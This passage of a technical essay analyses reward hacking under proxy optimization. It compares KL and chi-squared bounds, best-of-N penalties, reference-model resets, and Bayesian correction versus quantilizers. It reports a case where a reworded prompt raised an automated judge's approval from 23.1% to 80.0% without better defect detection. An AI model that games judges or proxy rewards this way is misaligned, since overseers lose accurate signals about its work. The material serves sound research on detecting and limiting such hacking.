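At a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the base model, optimizing proxy A nearly doubles the true reward, while optimizing proxy B removes most of it. Under the bounded-error inequality, average proxy error can rise by at most about 0.49 for A and 0.46 for B, and it actually rises by 0.04 and 0.36. The bound is fairly tight for B and very loose for A, and a designer can't tell from KL alone which case applies.

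For real prompts, developers usually limit the number of edits instead of KL, and a one-line edit can change behavior a lot. Wahi describes a prompt change in a production system that raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

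Best-of-N experiments give a cleaner comparison because the number of draws largely fixes the KL. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty that changes which answer the system picks. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers, so the network's prediction error on a new answer indicates how unfamiliar that answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's proxy reward.

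They drew up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and counted an answer's true reward as 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. The accuracies at N = 512 were:

| Score used to pick the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
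|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Each of the three rules ranks 512 answers and picks the top one. If ties and repeated answers are rare, all three have a KL of about 5.2 nats from the base model, and none makes any answer more than 512 times as likely. Yet their accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ranges from 1.7% to 22.1%. Accuracy differs because the rules make different answers more likely, not because some move further from the base model than others.

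The penalty works because it reorders the answers, which a change in β cannot do. It resembles the certificates that Ishikawa and Tamano subtract from a proxy reward, but the network's prediction error is not guaranteed to be as large as the proxy error. The choice of features also mattered. When the small network learned to predict a random network's features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%.

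Part of the gain may reflect formatting. The prompt specified a format for the final number. In one example from the paper, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in that format, while the penalty favored a short, correct answer that was. Formatting may also help explain the 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes many multiple-choice questions on which guessing would do better.

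Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty helps, but only in a simplified model where answers follow a normal distribution and both rewards are linear. In that model, best-of-N sampling without the penalty gets a fixed fraction of the best achievable true reward, so its true reward keeps growing with N. The proof therefore doesn't cover the decline in true reward that the penalty reduced in the experiments.

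### Soft best-of-N under a wrong reward

Soft best-of-N sampling draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, tested it on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with N up to 256 and GPT-4o judging how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft sampling reduced this decline. The effect was small, with average scores staying between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that penalizes the average density ratio performed about as well.

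The experiment compared methods at the same N, not the same KL. Aminian and colleagues scaled the proxy rewards to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model. With this scaling, soft best-of-N at β = 1/8 and N = 256, one of the settings they tested, has a KL of about 1.1 nats. Ordinary best-of-N has about the same KL at N = 7, and a KL of 4.5 nats at N = 256. Smoothing may therefore have helped only by reducing the amount of optimization, which a smaller N would also have done.

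They also prove an upper limit on regret, the amount by which expected true reward falls short of the best possible. The limit grows with the proxy's error and with how rare the best answers are under the base model. They calculated it for an artificial example where rewards are 0 or 1, 5% of the proxy's labels are wrong, and the base model gives a best answer 5% of the time. With 256 draws, the limit is 9.3 for ordinary best-of-N and 5.2 for soft best-of-N with the best β. Regret can't exceed 1 in this example, so neither limit guarantees anything, and the smaller limit for soft best-of-N doesn't show that it performs better.

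### Chi-squared penalties in tasks with many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their chi-squared theorem into a training method. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. If proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation with the true reward is r, the method maximizes

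E_Q[U] − √(1 − r²) · √χ²

As in their theorem, the divergence compares the states and actions that the two policies visit.

Liu and colleagues replace this objective with one based on their exact worst case. Its penalty has a multiplier of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy reward. The earlier and new multipliers are similar when the proxy is good (0.60 and 0.75 at r = 0.8) but differ widely when it is poor (0.95 and 3.2 at r = 0.3). The new method therefore optimizes a proxy much less strongly when the proxy correlates weakly with the true reward.

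In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly expected, since Liu and colleagues' method trains for the worst case over all rewards with the assumed correlation. Their policies also had higher and more consistent average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger evidence that the method is useful.

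This training uses the guarantee directly, because its objective is a lower bound on true reward. But the guarantee still depends on the designer's value for r. The method also has to estimate how often each policy visits each state, and the robustness of the results depends on the accuracy of those estimates. These experiments support penalizing a divergence suited to the assumed errors, but they don't test whether KL alone would have predicted the damage.

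### Effects of the training path

A designer can allow more optimization either by lowering β or by periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy. In theory these are equivalent, because two full rounds of optimization at the same β give the same distribution as one round at β/2.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference worked better than lowering β, even though the two procedures have the same optimum. The difference must therefore come from how training moves toward that optimum or where it stops. A bound that uses only the final KL can't account for it unless the two procedures also end at different distances from P.

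Resetting the reference also weakens any guarantee based on P if the designer tracks only the distance from the latest reference. With normally distributed proxy rewards, four full rounds at the same β produce 16 times the KL from P that one round does, because the square root of KL adds up across rounds.

Collecting new labels and retraining the reward model after each round, by contrast, changes the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit from its reinforcement learning formula, assuming that a and b stay constant across rounds and distances add up as above. Dividing a distance d into k rounds would then add b·d·log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the improvement of one. The researchers did not test this estimate, and the formula probably fails for very short rounds.

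Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on fixed comparison data, using three strengths of the penalty for leaving its reference model. They then trained each version further against a group of learned reward models and measured its true accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up how far the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, ran ahead of true accuracy, relative to its own:

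| β in the first stage | Total damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

Their explanation is that a stronger penalty makes the model's answers less diverse, and that later training then exploits the reward models' mistakes faster. But the three models were almost equally diverse after the first stage, with entropies between about 0.81 and 0.82. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's own theoretical argument, which implies that a larger β gives the Gibbs distribution more entropy.

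The comparison has other weaknesses. The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution. The proxy lagged behind true accuracy for most of the training, so the gap between proxy and true reward was usually negative, and the damage measure counts only the times when it was positive. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that some starting rewards were close to zero and made the ratios unstable. Three results can fall in six orders, so damage would increase steadily with β one time in six by chance.

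A firmer result of this kind would still be compatible with the bounds. They limit the possible damage at a given distance from a chosen base, but they allow a policy that starts closer to the original model to do worse than one that starts further away.

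## Worst-case bounds or Bayesian updating: the argument premise by premise

Experiments can show that a policy went wrong, but a designer needs a reason to limit optimization beforehand. The claim that bounds supply this reason, and Bayesian updating does not, rests on five premises:

1. Optimizing a proxy reward selects for its errors.
2. An agent with the right joint prior over U and V would maximize the expected true reward given the proxy reward, and would not need softness.
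3. Nobody has that prior, and a wrong one recreates the problem one level up.
4. The bounds need only facts about the base distribution.
5. Designers can find out those facts.

### Selection for error and when it does harm

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) named the disappointment that comes from picking the highest of several unbiased estimates. It arises even with few options. In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the true value of all three options is zero and the estimates have standard normal errors, so the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

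If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if it turns out to be worth less than forecast. When reliability varies, picking the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the true values of 30 options have a standard deviation of 1. Fifteen of the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other fifteen have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking option with a reliable estimate is worth about 1.55 on average and the best-looking one with an unreliable estimate about 0.78, but the unreliable estimate is the higher of the two more than 90% of the time.

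A proxy can also do harm by leaving something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the true reward is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Starting from x = y = 3, raising x first increases the true reward from 6 to about 6.58. After that, x can grow only if y falls, and the true reward ends at 4.25 when y reaches its minimum of zero. Starting from x = y = 2, the true reward also ends at 4.25, but that is an improvement on the initial 4. Neth proves that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than at the start if the starting point has some of an ignored good and if losing all of that good would always leave things worse than at the start.

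The premise about selection is therefore sound, but it doesn't imply that every optimized proxy does net harm.

### What the right prior would do

An agent with correct beliefs can compute W(a), the expected true reward of action a given all the proxy scores. The *AISC team report* proves that maximizing W leads to no predictable disappointment. The agent picks an action using only the scores, which W already takes into account, so the expected true reward of the chosen action equals its W. Smith and Winkler recommend the same correction. In the example with 30 options, this correction multiplies the reliable estimates by 0.8 and the unreliable ones by 0.2, and the agent then picks the option with the highest corrected estimate.

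The correction can also steer an agent away from the top scores. The *AISC team report* studies cases where some actions have much larger errors than others, so that extreme scores come mostly from unreliable actions. As a numerical example, suppose the true reward is standard normal and the proxy error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of actions and 5 for the other 10%. The agent can't tell which actions are which.

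| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.77 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Above a score of 5, the expected true reward recovers very slowly, reaching only 0.38 at a score of 10. If actions with all these scores are available, an agent with correct beliefs always takes one that scores about 2.5, without randomizing or applying a penalty for leaving a base distribution.

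Uncertainty about the proxy does not have this effect by itself. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a designer who thinks that errors in either direction are equally likely. He shows that such errors cancel in expectation, so the agent still maximizes the proxy. Armstrong then adds the information that maximizing this proxy would be worse than following some default policy. Suppose the default is worth 0, and the top-scoring policy has a proxy reward of 10 and a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. Learning that this policy is worse than the default lowers its expected true reward from 10 to about −5. But as a commenter objected, the agent may find a different policy that exploits the proxy in another way. If the runner-up scores 9.9 and has an independent error, its expected true reward is still 9.9.

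### How much a wrong prior costs

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The usual argument for that claim assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it can't count on having a true hypothesis. If all its hypotheses are false, it can repeatedly see its estimates turn out too high and never correct them. Demski suggests also requiring calibration, so that no systematic adjustment would improve the estimates. But an agent can calibrate itself only on values it has often encountered, and extreme values are rare.

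Demski also argues that a mixture of imperfect proxies is another imperfect proxy. Suppose an agent gives 50% probability to people wanting paperclips and 50% to their wanting staples. Turning all resources into paperclips scores 1 if people want paperclips and 0 if they want staples, an average of 0.5. If an object that serves both purposes does each only 45% as well, the average is 0.45, so the agent gambles everything on one of the two.

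Armstrong replied that this depends on value being proportional to resources. If value grows with the square root of resources, an even split achieves 71% of the maximum value under either hypothesis, so the agent hedges. A true hypothesis with a probability of only 10% would still get about 1% of the resources and 11% of its maximum value. Armstrong also proposed defining human values as the output of a specified procedure, which would guarantee that the right answer is among the hypotheses. Demski doubted that people have an exact utility function to find, but the two agreed that such information reduces the problem.

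The *AISC team report* describes what happens when an agent maximizes expected true reward under an estimated belief. The estimate is itself a proxy for the ideal calculation, so maximizing it selects for its errors. Adding beliefs about how wrong the estimate is only moves the problem up another level. How much this matters depends on how wrong the belief is. In the example with unreliable actions, suppose designers get everything right except the share of those actions, which is really 10%:

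| Believed share of unreliable actions | Score chosen | True reward expected | True reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 2.33 | 1.12 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 2.93 | 0.41 |

A tenfold underestimate loses about 30% of the achievable reward, and a hundredfold one loses about 75%. Too much pessimism loses less reward in this case.

Some mathematical results suggest that small mistakes can matter far more. According to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), two people with arbitrarily similar models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose the data had a probability of one in a billion under someone's model. If they add a hypothesis that predicts exactly those data and give it a prior probability of one in a million, its posterior probability is 99.9%. A longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under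 Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), notes that conclusions are robust when only a fixed number of parameters is in doubt. They become brittle when the analyst knows only a finite number of facts, such as a few averages, about something with infinitely many degrees of freedom. The second situation is closer to a designer's, but the added hypothesis has to fit the data in detail, so these results also describe worst cases. Someone who rejects worst-case reasoning about proxies should discount them for the same reason.

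Other results limit the loss from acting on a wrong belief. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) bounds what decision-makers lose by treating an approximate posterior as exact. In a simple bound of this type, if rewards lie in an interval of length M and no event's probability is off by more than ε, the chosen action's expected reward is at most 2Mε below the best action's. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.02. If losses can reach a million, the same ε only limits the shortfall to about 20,000, which is almost no guarantee when other rewards are near 1.

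An approximate Bayesian agent can also correct for selection directly, by subtracting a multiple of each estimate's standard deviation that grows with the number of options it compares. The largest of 40 independent normal errors averages about 2.16 standard deviations, and the largest of 200,000 about 4.5. Suppose one option has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimate of 14 with a standard deviation of 3. If these are the only two options, the second still looks better after the correction. If they are among 40 options, their corrected values are about 7.8 and 7.5, so the first looks better. Particle physicists make a similar adjustment when they search many places for a signal. However, the agent has to know roughly how large the errors are, how independent they are and how quickly their tails fall, and a bound on KL requires similar knowledge.

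One objection to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* was that nobody knows which prior to use. A hierarchical analysis can estimate part of the prior from the whole set of options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar paper a year later both use this method. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 5 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true values have a variance of about 1. The method works for typical options, but it gives little information about the rare ones that strong optimization finds.

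So a wrong prior recreates the problem, but often in a milder form. The case against Bayesian updating is strongest when possible losses are huge and the designer has little data on the actions that matter.

### What the bounds need instead

The four designers in the last table could have used their beliefs only to estimate k, the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions under P. If each then chose the quantilizer with the best guarantee, the results would be:

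| Believed share of unreliable actions | Estimated k | q chosen | True reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

The quantilizer obtains little more than half of what the correct Bayesian does, but a hundredfold mistake about unreliable actions hardly affects it. The Bayesian has to know the expected true reward at every score, whereas the quantilizer bound requires a single average. (A thousand test actions would also correct the mistaken Bayesian, since about a hundred of them would be unreliable.)

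This average depends both on the base distribution P and on how the proxy and the true reward differ on actions from P. Estimating it therefore requires knowing how people's actions turned out as well as what they did.

Choosing P takes judgment, as choosing a prior does. Both distributions rule out anything they assign zero probability, and both determine how much evidence or reward it takes to make something unusual likely. A wrong prior can produce false conclusions, but the quantilizer inequality holds for every P, and a poor P only makes k large or good actions rare. The *AISC team report* suggests that a correct prior would have to include everything the designer knows about where the proxy might fail, down to rules like "don't kill people". Actions drawn from a base distribution of ordinary human behavior follow most such rules without anyone listing them.

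But the designer still has to judge whether the measured P applies to the current situation, because no inequality about P can settle that. Actions that were safe when people took them in ordinary weeks may not be safe in a crisis.

### The price of a certificate

The premise that designers can find out the relevant facts is the weakest of the five. Suppose a designer wants to show that actions from P cause a disaster less than once in a million samples. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no disaster in n independent samples would be (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−pn). This falls to 5% when n is about log 20 divided by p, so for p = 10⁻⁶ the designer needs about three million samples without a disaster. If one sample did cause a disaster, the designer would need about 4.7 million in total. At a minute per check, three million checks take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

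The optimized system needs an even stricter certificate, because a quantilizer can make disasters up to 1/q times as frequent. To keep them below one in a million in use, the designer needs:

| q | Disaster rate to certify under P | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Testing the 0.01-quantilizer directly would take only three million clean samples. When direct testing is possible, it gives a better guarantee for the same effort, as with held-out tests of language models. The bound is useful when testing the optimized system would itself risk the disaster, or when P already has a long record. If people have made 300 million similar decisions with known outcomes, those decisions can serve as the samples. The bound from that record also holds for every quantilizer with the same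 q, whatever its proxy.

A set of n samples can't support a claim that a rate is far below 1/n. A designer who has 10,000 disaster-free samples and believes that the disaster rate is one in a billion must have some other reason, such as an understanding of how disasters happen, and that reason plays the role of a prior. A limit on the disaster rate also doesn't determine the average cost. The earlier one-in-a-million disaster alone adds 1 to k, so k can be as sensitive to tiny changes in P as a posterior is to tiny changes in a model.

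### The charge of pessimism

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), also by Armstrong, argues that worst-case rules waste value. Suppose an agent is unsure which variables matter and maximizes the lowest reward across all the possibilities. If one possibly vital variable has already gone below zero, the agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong argues more broadly that any good reason for caution can go into a Bayesian calculation, as an estimate of how bad the feared problem is and how much to give up to avoid it. He concedes that no such calculation helps if the designer has left out a key variable.

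The quantilizer bound is less extreme than that rule because its worst case covers only errors with a given average under P. Even so, in the example with unreliable actions, the designer who knows k is guaranteed only 0.55. The designer actually obtains 0.90, but could have obtained 1.60 with correct beliefs.

The main answer, from a comment on Armstrong's post, is that worst cases are realistic if something selects for them. In the comment, a driver has to cross ground where an opponent has laid mines, some of which are duds. Suppose there are three roads and one mine, which would go off with probability 90% on the first road, 60% on the second and 30% on the third. A driver who thinks each road is equally likely to be mined always takes the third and expects a 10% risk. An opponent who anticipates this mines that road, and the risk is 30%. If the driver instead picks a road at random, with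 probabilities of 18%, 27% and 55%, the risk is about 16% wherever the mine is.

Optimizing a proxy favors actions that the proxy overrates, even when no one is trying to exploit it. How close the resulting error comes to the worst case depends on the proxy. In the three-action example, the Gibbs distribution at β = 1 has an average error of 1.19, and the maximum for any distribution with the same KL is 1.35. In the example with unreliable actions, a 0.1-quantilizer has an average error of about 2.1, and the bound is 3.8. The worst case is therefore a fair approximation when high scores are mostly due to error, but too pessimistic when they mostly reflect true quality. If people are deliberately looking for the proxy's weaknesses, the minefield comparison fits much better.

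### Where the two views give different instructions

The two views treat uncertainty about k differently when setting the strength of optimization. With proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guaranteed true reward is highest at q = √(2k). Suppose k is 0.005 with probability 90% and 0.08 with probability 10%. A worst-case designer uses 0.08 and sets q = 0.4, which guarantees a true reward of 0.60. For a fixed q, the guarantee is linear in k, so a Bayesian can use the average k, 0.0125, and set q = 0.16. This raises the expected guarantee from 0.77 to 0.84, but guarantees only about 0.42 if k turns out to be 0.08.

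In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020), Armstrong objects that there is no principled way to choose q, since true reward might collapse below some value of q in one possible world and stay flat in another. A bound on k gives a value for q, as in the proposal to set q from a generalization bound, but only for worlds where that bound holds. The KL version often gives no stopping point. Pessimism may not even indicate which choice is safer. Armstrong imagines an AI system that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, where pressing it might start a launch or cancel one.

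A Bayesian with settled beliefs never needs to randomize. Even in the minefield example, a driver who knew the opponent's probabilities would find all three roads equally risky and could take any of them. Under worst-case reasoning, randomizing can be strictly better. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds cases in which every rule that minimizes worst-case regret sometimes randomizes. Suppose a policy's effect could be anything from −1 to 2 and no further data can narrow that range. Always adopting the policy risks a regret of 1 and never adopting it risks 2, but adopting it with probability 2/3 limits expected regret to 0.67.

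If the errors are heavy-tailed, a Bayesian who knows their distribution chooses an action with a moderate score over one with an extreme score. A designer who limits only the KL divergence has no guarantee, and one who limits the density ratio still samples from the highest scores. The errors in the example with unreliable actions have a similar effect over the scores that matter. In that example, 37% of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices are unreliable, and its true reward averages 1.15.

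These instructions can be combined. If the quantilizer ranks actions by expected true reward instead of raw score, its average rises to 1.36 with the same density ratio of 10. If the designer wrongly believes that only 0.1% of actions are unreliable, the quantilizer still averages 1.30, whereas maximizing under the same belief gave 0.41. The cap on the density ratio limits the loss when the Bayesian correction is wrong.

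The two approaches can also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a designer tests 10,000 actions and one causes a disaster. A Bayesian lowers the estimates for that action and similar ones and goes on maximizing over the rest. The upper limit on the disaster rate rises from about 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000. If a disaster is a loss of 1 and there are no other hidden losses, the best q rises from 0.024 to 0.031 for all actions alike. If the designer instead learns that the proxy overrates every action by exactly 0.1, the Bayesian's choice doesn't change, because the ranking is the same. Someone who mechanically added 0.1 to a k of 0.005 would raise q from 0.10 to 0.46 for no benefit, when subtracting the constant from the proxy would have been enough.

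Neth discusses a response called "chill optimization", which requires neither a prior nor a value for k. The designer optimizes the proxy until true reward visibly starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better proxy. To do this, the designer needs only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true reward may fall from the start, and it can't prevent a rare disaster that gives no warning. It also assumes that the system can be switched off.

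Demski finds it appealing that quantilizers permit more optimization as certainty about the true reward grows, but the new certainty has to concern the base distribution the system actually uses. Although a Bayesian can use today's posterior as tomorrow's prior without losing anything, a designer who uses a quantilizer's output distribution as the next base weakens the guarantee unless someone measures the hidden costs again in between. Resetting the reference model in RLHF has the same effect.
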